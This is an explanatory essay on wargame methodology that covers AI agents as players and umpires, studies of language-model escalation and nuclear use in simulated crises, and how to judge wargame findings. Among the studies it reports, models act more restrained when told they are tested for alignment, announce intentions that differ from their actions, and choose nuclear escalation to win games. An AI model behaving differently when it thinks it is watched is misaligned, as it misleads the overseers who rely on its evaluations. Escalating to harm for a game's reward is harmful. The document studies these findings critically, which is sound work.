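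For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)² members, where *s* is the standard deviation of the results and *d* is the difference the exercise makes. If offices' response times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes and the exercise saves 20 minutes, each group needs about 16 offices. Effects on profits are far harder to detect. If firms' annual profit growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a game adds 2 points, each group needs about 400 firms.

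Researchers could judge a business wargame by a result closer to the decision, such as whether it helped managers foresee and prepare for competitors' responses. Before each product launch, managers would list the ways competitors might respond, and a random half of the launches would also go through a game. Six months later, researchers would compare how often the list had included the competitors' actual response, and how often the firm had prepared for it, in launches with and without a game. A consumer-goods company with thirty launches a year could have a first answer within two years. A company that considers one merger a decade would never have enough cases of its own, and would have to rely on evidence from firms with more decisions to study.

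## Military exercises and AI models as players

Military planners use games to study how AI changes conflicts that people direct, and whether an AI model can take part in the game itself as a player, adviser or umpire. A July 2026 exercise involved both: members of the US Congress defended the United States against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and an AI agent chose the attacks.

### Lawmakers against an AI opponent

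CSIS ran the exercise on 21 July for members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with China. A bipartisan group played the US government. In the scenario, described in Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027. The players didn't know whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. They had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis.

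CSIS trained an agent called Red Kraken on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, then had it play Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved the AI systems that increasingly run transport, such as logistics software and sensors. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

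The lawmakers first spread their defences. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs, the agent also attacked logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers with government customers. In the third move, it targeted the data that AI-enabled software uses to forecast demand and schedule cargo. Corrupted data is harder to notice than a closed port, and planners who trust it may send scarce ships to the wrong place.

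The rules explain part of this pattern. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each target. An attacker who saw this would need five tokens to win a target, so it could win four and ignore the rest. CSIS describes Red Kraken's attacks as responses to the American moves, and an attacker who moves second under these rules will usually find a gap in a broad defence. The more useful result is that the lawmakers protected the hubs but not the commercial services that military transport depends on.

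CSIS says the exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, and it wants Congress to test draft bills against such agents. There is little evidence that the agent mimics Beijing well. An agent trained on past Chinese operations will produce attacks that resemble them, whether or not Beijing would do the same in 2027. CSIS reports no comparison with moves China experts would have chosen. A bill that works against one agent could also fail against an opponent with different habits.

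The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who led the lawmakers' participation. He wanted to explore including cyber weapons in American military sales abroad, and called Taiwan "ill-prepared" for such a fight. The targets in the game were American transport networks, so he probably didn't base his view of Taiwan's defences on the game.

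### Testing how much to delegate

A military game could use the lawmakers' crisis to test how much of the defence to hand over to software. Suppose a program that detects an intrusion can disconnect a port's computers at once, which loses six hours of port time. If the program has to wait for an officer's approval, a false alarm causes no delay at the port, but a real attack closes it for 72 hours. Automatic disconnection loses less port time on average when the probability that an alarm is real exceeds 6 ÷ 72, or about 8%.

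If one alarm in five is real, delegating to the automatic system loses an average of 6 hours per alarm, while waiting for the officer loses 14.4. An analyst might not consider how an opponent would respond, but a player on the other side could notice that every false alarm now closes the port for six hours, and set off so many that only one in twenty is real. Waiting for the officer would then lose only 3.6 hours per alarm, so the defender would have been better off without the automatic system.

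The organisers can also time the officer's decisions. If people decide quickly enough to limit a real attack to 24 hours, the break-even probability rises to 25%. Training the officers might then be a better investment than giving the program more authority.

### How a language model plays

Computers have long played games with fixed moves, such as chess. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 works on AI in wargames and sorted the games by how much freedom players and umpires have. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first made it possible for computers to take part in games where both can do anything they can put into words.

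*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an open-source program from IQT Labs built for open-ended wargames. The program keeps a written history of the game. When a player has to move, it sends the model that history, a short description of the player's role (a persona), and a question, normally "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model answers in ordinary prose.

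The history is the player's memory of the game, so organisers can keep moves secret by giving each player a different, incomplete history. For a team, the program collects the members' answers and has a designated leader combine them.

A model can also serve as the control team. The program gives it every player's plan, tells it to combine the plans into a story of what happens over a set period, such as the next month, and adds the story to the history. Real crises include riots and terrorist attacks that no leader ordered. Hogan and Brennen got the model to supply such events by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction. In its poor rulings, the model usually repeated an earlier turn or made up plans that the players never proposed. A person can take over any of these roles through a web page.

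Snow Globe can play a game of HAIWIRE in less than one minute on a home computer's graphics card, while a small group of people takes twenty minutes or more. Hogan and Brennen also ran a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, 20 times for each of three combinations of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 runs with a dove and a hawk, and 14 runs with two hawks.

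The difference between 1 and 14 is far too large to be chance, but a gap like the one between 1 and 4 would arise by chance about a third of the time. The personas also nearly determine the result, because the hawks were instructed to pursue their goals even if that meant starting a war, and the doves to avoid war at all costs. The runs therefore show that the models follow their roles, which an organiser needs to know, but they are little evidence about real hawks.

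### Intelligence officers with AI assistants

The CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation and In-Q-Tel, the parent of IQT Labs, later used Snow Globe to study how intelligence officers might work with AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people responded to a geopolitical crisis. Each had an AI assistant and could choose its temperament from a list that included Pacifist, Aggressor, Tactician and Strategist.

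In an earlier trial, the organisers had used Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on an ordinary laptop. Players treated it as a search engine and became frustrated when it failed. The model also drifted towards diplomatic negotiation whatever its persona. For the April game, the organisers switched to the much larger GPT-4o and handed out a user guide with sample prompts.

The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5. Three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and all who responded said it "seemed accurate". There were six players, so a figure of three-quarters means that probably only four answered. Their impression of accuracy is also weak evidence, because the countries in the game were partly invented. Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts, asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning.

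The suggestions are the more promising result because a player can judge an idea without trusting its source. A fair test would give a second group of officers the same crisis and a human colleague to consult instead of an AI model, then ask outside judges which group's new options were worth pursuing.

### A model plays Russia

Playing an enemy is harder than advising, because the other players have to learn something from the enemy's behaviour. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a military escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, in the Arctic.

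The institute's prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, giving the most to the Putin regime, and required a single national decision each turn. It also penalised escalation, averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home to set the penalty. The weights could change slightly during the game. For instance, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

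The model was a difficult opponent for the NATO players. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic crude oil, and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument.

The institute asked the attachés and four outside experts on Russia to judge the model's realism. They recognised Russia's habit of applying deniable pressure, but found the model too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, used a personal channel between leaders, or reacted out of proportion to an insult. It also got some facts wrong. It justified a "safety zone" with a 1974 convention on safety at sea that provides for no such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during play, and it offered Poland better terms for liquefied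 natural gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland.

Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to the models' training. A single game cannot show how much each contributed, but replaying it without the penalty would be an easy first step. Some participants also felt that the pressure kept rising whatever NATO did. This is a worse fault in a deterrence game than excessive logic, because players cannot learn what would stop an opponent that doesn't respond to them.

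The institute did not have a human play Russia for comparison with the model. It could ask a specialist to play the same turns, then show reviewers both sets of moves without saying which came from the model.

### Escalation, from 2024 to newer models

Much of the concern about AI in wargames goes back to an experiment that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how models ran eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All five models escalated at first, even when the starting situation was neutral. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and violent or nuclear actions were rare. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

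Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the study's main result was that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

In Payne's own experiment, three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

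| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its rivals began ignoring its threats. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons as the deadline approached, against opponents that still predicted restraint. All-out nuclear war was rare: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly turned some actions into more extreme ones.

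Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change. In a simpler experiment, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that models fought more often when they knew when the game would end. Four models went to war in 65% of 80 ordinary games and in all 80 games that they knew would last exactly ten periods. Allowing them to communicate reduced the share to 42.5%. The effect of a known ending makes it worth hiding the end of the game from models, as well as from human teams like those in Intelligence Rising.

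*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A player who uses nuclear weapons in 2% of decisions has a 28% chance of doing so at least once in a game of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. That is still far below the 64% to 86% in the table. The tasks also differed. Payne's models played leaders trying to win a long contest, while those in the benchmark recommended one action in answer to one question. Newer models therefore seem reluctant to use nuclear weapons when someone asks for advice,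 but much less reluctant when a game rewards them for winning.

Neither experiment had human players for comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as students who had played four simulations at American universities. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Choosing at random among the three to six options for each decision would produce a match 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the models did hardly better than chance. The students were not experts, so how aggressive newer models are compared with experienced officials remains an open question.

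### When a model rules on the moves

An AI umpire can distort a game even if every player is human. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026), who runs a wargaming consultancy, measured how much the rulings vary by having AI judges rule again on 378 actions from nine games, with the same dice rolls.

In these games, players state how likely an action is to succeed, and the umpire turns that into a target for a 20-sided die. Under the rulebook, a claimed chance of *p*% gives a target of (100 − *p*) ÷ 5 + 1, and good arguments add a bonus to the roll. One player claimed 60%, which gave a target of 9. The die showed 10 and the bonus was 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target of 12 for the same action, with no bonus, so the action failed.

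When judges ruled on the same actions twice, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed if they started from the rulebook's target and adjusted it, and 14% to 16% changed if they set the target themselves. In a game of 42 actions, that is one or two changed outcomes in the first case and about six in the second. In a live game, each change would also affect what players did next.

A panel of four models, acting as umpire, reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but most of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only that total would conclude that the umpire made almost no difference.

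The rulebook gives consistent rulings, but they can still be bad because they rely on the player's own estimate of the chance of success. A player who claims a 90% chance instead of 60% has to roll at least 3 instead of at least 9. It may be best to have someone without a stake in the action set the target beforehand, and to let the model adjust it within limits if it gives a reason.

Models can also choose which events to introduce. In *Crisis-Bench* (2026), a model picks the next event from a fixed pool of 15 instead of inventing one. If the model invented events freely, one player could get a trivial crisis and another an impossible one, and their results would not be comparable.

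### What repetition cannot fix

Three facilitators took almost four years to collect 43 games of Intelligence Rising. A researcher with a language model can run that many in an afternoon, change one detail and run them all again. Repeated runs help test a game before people play it, because they soon expose any rule that lets one side win every time. They also help find unusual moves. If one run in a thousand contains a clever attack on a port's software supplier, the organiser can give that move to a human red team.

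Repeating a wargame with an AI model only improves the estimate of how the model behaves. When war breaks out in 65% of 80 games, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and 8,000 games would reduce it to about 1 point. If real governments in the same position would fight 30% of the time, the extra games would not correct that difference.

Agreement between runs also does not make a model safe to rely on. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

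Small changes to the prompt can have large effects. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 21 to 7. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 of them when it was added. A model that looks restrained in an obvious safety test may therefore behave differently in a wargame.

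Models' advice can also vary with the country they advise and the language they use. On average, the models in the benchmark chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of escalation answers when they advised North Korea, but in 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may partly reflect real doctrine and partly stereotype. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision about a nuclear launch in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

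Researchers can compare a model's decisions with historical cases, but the model may already know how those cases ended. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) mentions WarAgent, a project that replayed both world wars with language models, and IQT has connected Snow Globe to a database of 496 historical crises. If a model playing Austria-Hungary in July 1914 declares war on Serbia, it may have reasoned its way to that decision or recalled what happened.

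Removing the names and dates doesn't fully eliminate hindsight. *Frontier Autolab* (2026), a study of simulated companies over fifty years of technological change, identifies two other sources of it. The person who writes a briefing may mention only the developments that turned out to matter, and a judge who knows the outcome may mistake a lucky decision for foresight.

### Checks before relying on the runs

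1. Ask every important question at least five times, with the options in a different order each time. In the benchmark, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and 24% of the prompts drew both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Report the split instead of picking one answer.

2. Remove the instructions from the prompt one at a time. If a finding disappears along with an escalation penalty or a hawkish goal, the organisers put it there themselves.

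3. Repeat the runs with a model from another developer, with different countries in the same roles, and without any hint that the model is taking a test. A conclusion that survives only one wording isn't ready for a minister.

4. Make sure that a player can back down without automatically losing. If no run ever contains a concession, find out whether the scoring makes concessions pointless.

5. Have the umpire rule again on the moves behind each main conclusion. Epstein found that one published conclusion from the exercise depended on just 15 rulings, so a few reversals could overturn it.

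6. Give the transcripts to someone who knows the subject. A thousand runs can all contain the same false claim about gas exports, and no statistical test will find it.

7. For a historical case, ask the model to name the events behind the disguise. If it can, use a case from after its training ended, or an invented one.

8. Play the scenario several times with people whose experience fits the roles. If they make a choice that never appeared in the model's runs, find out why before using the runs to advise anyone.

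## Judging what the results show

Most people who use a game's results did not attend it, so they have to decide how much to believe of an after-action report that often comes from the sponsor's own staff. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, warns that a game can produce "valid-looking garbage", and that an amateur or a con artist can run a large, expensive game that looks like a success.

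Rubel counts knowledge as valid if it matches the world closely enough to help solve a problem. Games mostly yield what he calls indicative knowledge, which points to possibilities and to causes that might have certain effects. The reader must judge whether the same causes would operate outside the game. Some mundane findings need much less judgement and are often the most reliable in a report. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally in a disaster. It had expected the help to arrive without a request. That rule holds however crude the game was, and a phone call would confirm it.

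### Four kinds of finding

Suppose the agency considering compulsory safety tests reads in a report that "investor pressure caused labs to abandon safety testing". That sentence mixes what a player did, the player's reason, a ruling by the control team and the organisers' opinion.

| Kind of finding | In the agency's game | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What a player decided | The second lab cut its testing in turn 3 | The log of moves |
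| Why | The player feared losing the lab's largest investor | Notes from the time, because players tidy up their reasons later |
| What the rules made happen | The control team ruled that the investor really would leave | The written ruling, and a replay with the opposite ruling |
| What the organisers infer | Investors are the main threat to safety testing | Evidence from outside the game, such as real funding contracts |

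A player's decision is evidence of how one person reacted to one briefing, while a ruling is evidence only of what the control team believed. If the result depends mainly on rulings, it mostly reflects the designers' opinions, even though a dozen people took part.

Rubel suggests reading the record of a game as a kind of artificial military history, using a method from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz: establish the facts, trace effects back to causes, then evaluate the means people used. The comparison is limited because a game result that an analyst cannot explain may come only from a die roll or an umpire's decision, while a real defeat that a historian cannot explain is still evidence that something unknown was at work.

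The US Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 shows how a control team's ruling can shape a game's findings. Commanders on the American side had to decide very fast to avoid catastrophic losses. The control team, which played the national leadership, was under pressure from the game's directors and approved aggressive action almost at once. This allowed the American side to strike first and win overwhelmingly, and the organisers concluded that fast, networked command was highly valuable. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks that conclusion is invalid because the national leadership was played unrealistically.

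The type of adjudication limits what a reader can conclude. Under rigid rules, an analyst can trace the outcome back to the decisions behind it, provided the tables used to determine results are sound. In free adjudication, umpires sometimes start from the situation the sponsor needs for the next turn and work out what must have happened to produce it. Such a game can still reveal a flaw in a plan, but it can't show who would win.

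### What repeated runs can show

If an event occurs in a share *p* of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this to the four runs of Robot Insurgency and the 43 games of Intelligence Rising.

| | 4 runs | 43 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing an event that occurs in 5% of runs | 19% | 89% |
| Highest plausible rate of an event that never appeared | 53% | 6.7% |
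| Lowest plausible rate of an event that appeared every time | 47% | 93% |

The second row is a 95% upper bound on the true rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true rate were above 53%, four runs would all pass without the event less than 5% of the time. So if no group considered shutting down the power grid in four runs, it could still be true that half of all groups would consider it. The third row works the same way in the other direction.

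A finding that "all four groups" raised a topic can also be due to chance. A topic that comes up in half of all sessions will come up in four out of four about 6% of the time. If an analyst tracks 30 such topics, about two will come up in all four sessions by chance. A reader should ask whether the organisers named the topic before play or noticed it afterwards.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent, which they seldom are. Three facilitators ran the Intelligence Rising games, about 14 each. If results from games with the same facilitator had a correlation of only 0.2, the usual correction would make the 43 games equivalent to about 12 independent ones (43 / (1 + 13.3 × 0.2)). The upper bound for an event that never appeared would then rise from 6.7% to over 20%. Missing records also raise the upper bound. An event that appears on none of the facilitators' 17 forms could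 still occur in 16% of games.

Rubel describes a large military organisation that pooled the results of many wargames and gave more weight to whatever came up most often. But its system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and organisers kept inviting the same ones. One person could repeat a favourite theory at six games and make it look like a well-supported finding. Rubel would instead combine different findings from several games, such as a flaw in communications from one and a shortage of weapons from another, without counting how often each appeared.

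Even a perfect count gives the rate of an event in the game, not in the world.

### Two Cold War games with opposite results

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of RAND each built a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reconstructs both games from the archives.

The mathematicians played their wargame over two weeks in 1954. The players jointly managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could see one another's boards. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union attacked each other with hydrogen bombs among their first moves, and the player in charge of an invented Middle East then occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war, after about two simulated years.

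RAND's social scientists thought this design absurd, so they designed their own game and played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists played the governments of countries they knew and sent their moves secretly to referees, who could leak them. A "Committee on Nature" introduced events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. Thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, spent nearly all their time for a month on the fourth round. No round escalated to the use of nuclear weapons. W. P. Davison, who later took the game to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recalled that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility".

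The article attributes the difference to realism, which made the second group feel the seriousness of the decision. That is plausible, and Davison's recollection supports it, but the two games also differed in almost every other way. The social scientists told most teams to act as they thought their governments really would, and real governments had held back from nuclear war since 1945. The mathematicians' rules could reward a first strike, so a player with normal feelings who calculated the losses might still have bombed first. In their loss table, a country that had not yet been hit that year could destroy 50% of its target's capital and 30% of its forces, while one that had already been hit usually destroyed 30% of the capital and 15% of the forces. (A third level of attack did the same damage in every case.)

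An organiser could separate these explanations by giving the social scientists' players the mathematicians' loss table, or by hiding the boards in the mathematicians' game, but nobody seems to have tried either. Later games at MIT followed the social scientists' model, and players used nuclear weapons in only 2 of 26. With so few games, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%, and it would apply only to games of that style.

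### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most notorious dispute over a game's results concerns Millennium Challenge, a $250 million American exercise held in July and August 2002. More than 13,500 people at 25 locations took part in the exercise, which combined real and simulated troops to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. His forces attacked from commercial ships and used other unconventional means, defeating the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). The controllers restored most of the battle group's ships and continued the exercise. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the event "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

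Van Riper wrote his own report that August, but the public could not read it until 2024. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) lists the restrictions on his side and rates how far each would distort the assessment. He calls some of them minor, but not the count of sunken ships. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged from the computer results that the Americans had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers recorded four ships destroyed, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. They had worked backwards from the smallest number of ships the American side needed to continue.

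A fault in the simulation favoured Van Riper by preventing American defences from shooting down air-launched missiles. The fault doesn't explain the defeat, because when the naval officer removed every hit by such missiles, only one ship, the cruiser Antietam, came off the list of losses.

The restrictions tightened as the exercise went on. At one stage, only American troops could start a fight on land at night. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, so that the simulated battle would match the schedule of the real troops. After that, Van Riper wrote, the Americans no longer faced a thinking enemy commander. American ships also fired 117 missiles at incoming ballistic missiles, but they could have had only 50, even if those first 50 had arrived a year early.

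Van Riper was not neutral, because the controllers had erased his victory. But he quotes their messages with dates and times, which makes his account easier to check than a general complaint about rigging. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002) notes that officials called Millennium Challenge a wargame, an exercise and an experiment, often in the same paragraph, and the confusion started with this unclear purpose. A training exercise has to continue after a disaster because thousands of troops are waiting, whereas an experiment should record the disaster as its result. Restoring the ships was reasonable for training, but it meant that nothing afterward could count as a fair test of the concept.

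One simulated attack cannot settle whether small boats can destroy an American fleet, although that is the popular lesson. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval affairs, argues that a capable navy would cut the boats' communications and destroy them with helicopters, and points out that Iraqi boats fared terribly against helicopters at the Battle of Bubiyan. The simulated attack did give the Navy a good reason to investigate.

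Umpires can have a legitimate reason to restore a sunk ship in a wargame. In a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway, umpires refloated a carrier that American bombers had sunk, and historians often cite this as proof of arrogance. Rubel defends the umpires because high-flying bombers rarely hit ships, and these had succeeded only through a lucky die roll. In his view, the staff's real mistake was to ignore the possibility of an American ambush.

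### Signs of a faulty result

Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives. That helps a designer, but a game meant to win over an audience can be healthy by this definition and still mislead people who read about it. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), half of the working group asked how to make a good game, and the other half studied games that deceive the people who rely on them.

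Research on scientific fraud has identified three risk factors: the people responsible already think they know the answer, their careers depend on it, and nobody expects others to be able to reproduce the result exactly. All three are common in wargaming. Their presence doesn't prove that anyone has cheated, and many of the people who distort a game sincerely believe they are right.

The table draws on their work and on Rubel's, and lists faults that a reader can look for without having seen the game.

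| Fault | Sign in the record | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers changed results to keep to the schedule | Two different counts of the same losses | Publish both counts, and draw no conclusions from later turns |
| Players took risks they would avoid in life | Valuable forces left exposed, or a gamble on the last turn | Hide the end of the game and ask what each player would do the next day |
| A lucky roll decided the outcome | One or two rolls separate victory from defeat | Replay from that point with the average result |
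| The organisers counted opinions as results | Many sentences beginning "participants agreed" | List only plans, decisions and rulings |
| Players didn't understand the plan they were testing | They never used its main features | Train them and play again |
| The sponsor judged its own idea | Its staff played the home side or ruled on moves | Put them on the opposing side and bring in outside reviewers |
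| The summary omits an awkward event | The log contains a setback that the conclusions ignore | Have someone independent write a second summary from the log |
| The finding answers a different question | A game about combat supports advice on diplomacy | Design a new game for the new question |

Games that simulate fighting near Taiwan can reveal military problems. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns analysts against reusing these games to study how to prevent the war, because political questions need different information.

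Luck is easy to misjudge. In a board game at the Naval War College, a weak fleet could score a hit only on a roll of 1 or 2 on a ten-sided die. It hit about five times in a row and crippled a much larger force. The chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. But the chance of such a streak somewhere in a game with 100 rolls is about 2.4%, so an organiser who runs 40 games should expect to see one. Rubel objects that a die is a poor substitute for everything the designers left out. Real crews would be very unlikely to perform brilliantly five separate times in an afternoon.

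### Games as persuasion

The White House's 1998 game on bioterrorism is a standard example of a game that influenced government spending, but the claim has become stronger as it has been repeated. Perla and McGrady give a novel most of the credit for President Clinton's request for $294 million. Washingtonian's *The Power of Wargaming* cites them but says that the game impressed Clinton so much that he asked for the money, and that the novel had only prepared him. Neither account shows what he would have requested without the game. It helps to check claims like this against the earliest account.

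Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes an "inner" game, in which the players compete, from an "outer" game, which concerns who paid for the event, who took part and who publicised the outcome. In *What Wargames Really Reveal* (2023), she argues that the outer game is often more informative. In April 2023, members of the US House committee on competition with China played through an invasion of Taiwan. Afterwards, while the committee was considering a multibillion-dollar package of military aid, its chairman, Mike Gallagher, said that the United States needed to "arm Taiwan to the teeth".

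Schneider points out that most of these games assume China intends to invade, and have players discuss how to defend Taiwan rather than whether to. One lawmaker said the game had "reaffirmed" that China's leader thinks about invasion every day, although it contained no information about what he thinks. The aid may still have been a good idea. The game could help the members understand what an invasion would involve, but not how likely one was.

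Officials can lend a game authority just by attending. In 2009 the Pentagon planned a game on how many troops to send to Afghanistan. Douglas Lute, an adviser to President Obama, urged other departments to stay away. He thought the designers had already chosen the answer, and he didn't want to give it legitimacy.

Gallagher defended the exercises by saying that they push people "outside their intellectual comfort zone". A contributor to The Hill replied that nothing is more comfortable for Congress than playing at war. The organisers of Fast Dragon, another exercise for lawmakers, wrote in War on the Rocks that they used an imagined war to make members think about how to deter a real one. That defence is fair if the exercise includes a choice that could prevent the war, but if every path leads to an invasion, members will mostly learn to buy weapons.

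Perla and McGrady argue for vivid games because officials who play them are responsible for what happens, whereas in a briefing they only hear about a crisis and in a novel they only imagine one. Players can make a mistake, feel its consequences and try again, which real crises rarely allow. Davison saw something like this at RAND, where people who had called for bold policies became cautious once they had to choose. Perla and McGrady also cite an experiment in which students took longer to confirm that George Washington was the first US president after reading a suspenseful account of his election. The story seems to have made them briefly less sure of something they knew well, though Perla and McGrady admit that this doesn't prove much.

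If they are right, though, vividness can make a false premise just as convincing as a true one. They say that games change people "for good or ill". A vivid game is a good way to teach a lesson that other evidence supports, but it is dangerous to rely on one to establish a new lesson.

### The case against AGI scenarios

Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argues that many scenarios about artificial general intelligence rest on contradictory premises, from which any conclusion logically follows. Lindsay finds examples in a book on AI by Henry Kissinger and others, in which no leader can trust even the best intelligence, yet machines kill with great precision. Lindsay also distrusts smooth curves of AI progress because they look exact but depend on doubtful assumptions, and notes that AI companies and defence contractors can sell more by warning that a rival is about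 to win.

The charge of contradiction is too strong, since one country could be blind while another aims perfectly. But the danger is real in a game whose scenario doesn't fix what the AI can do, because the control team can make the AI all-powerful in one turn and helpless in the next, and so justify any ending. Readers can check for this by comparing the rulings with a list of the AI's abilities and limits that the designers wrote before play.

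Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress so often that such a confident estimate looks hard to defend, even though Lindsay defined AGI as a single system that beats people at every mental task. Lindsay's criticism of scenarios doesn't depend on the estimate. The best point may be that dramatic stories draw attention away from other risks, such as commanders trusting a mediocre system too much, officers forgetting how to work without it, or a financial crash when AI disappoints investors. A sponsor can respond by replaying the same scenario with an AI that is merely useful and often wrong. If officials still can't agree on who may switch it off, the finding holds without assuming superintelligence.

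### From a finding to a tested plan

One of the better examples of repeating a game is the Sigma series, which American officials played in the 1960s about the Vietnam War. In the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, Schneider recounts that the first game predicted a war lasting years and drawing in more than 500,000 American soldiers. Supporters of strategic bombing objected that the umpires had underrated it, and supporters of gradual escalation also disliked the result. The officials played again that September and got a very similar answer. This made it harder to blame the result on one set of rulings, though a second game by the same designers can repeat their assumptions.

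The finding apparently had no effect. The political scientist Reid Pauly told the Harvard Political Review (*Games Without Frontiers*) that it may never have reached President Johnson, who preferred informal lunches with close advisers to reports from the military staff. Rubel's remedy is to have the people who ran the game report the results directly to the head of the sponsoring organisation, before anyone else can soften them.

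For the agency, the steps might look like this:

1. Turn the finding into a claim that could be false. "Incentives matter" is useless. "Contracts worth $100 million a turn keep the second lab testing after a rival has cut back" is something a player can disprove.

2. Mark which parts came from players, from rulings and from the organisers. If a single ruling supports the claim, reverse it and replay from that turn.

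3. Read the log before the summary, and ask whoever played the opposition for a separate account. Van Riper's took 22 years to come out.

4. Check what the real world can already answer. The agency can ask several investors whether they have ever tied funding to a release date.

5. Write a draft plan that states its cost, the person responsible and the assumption most likely to sink it.

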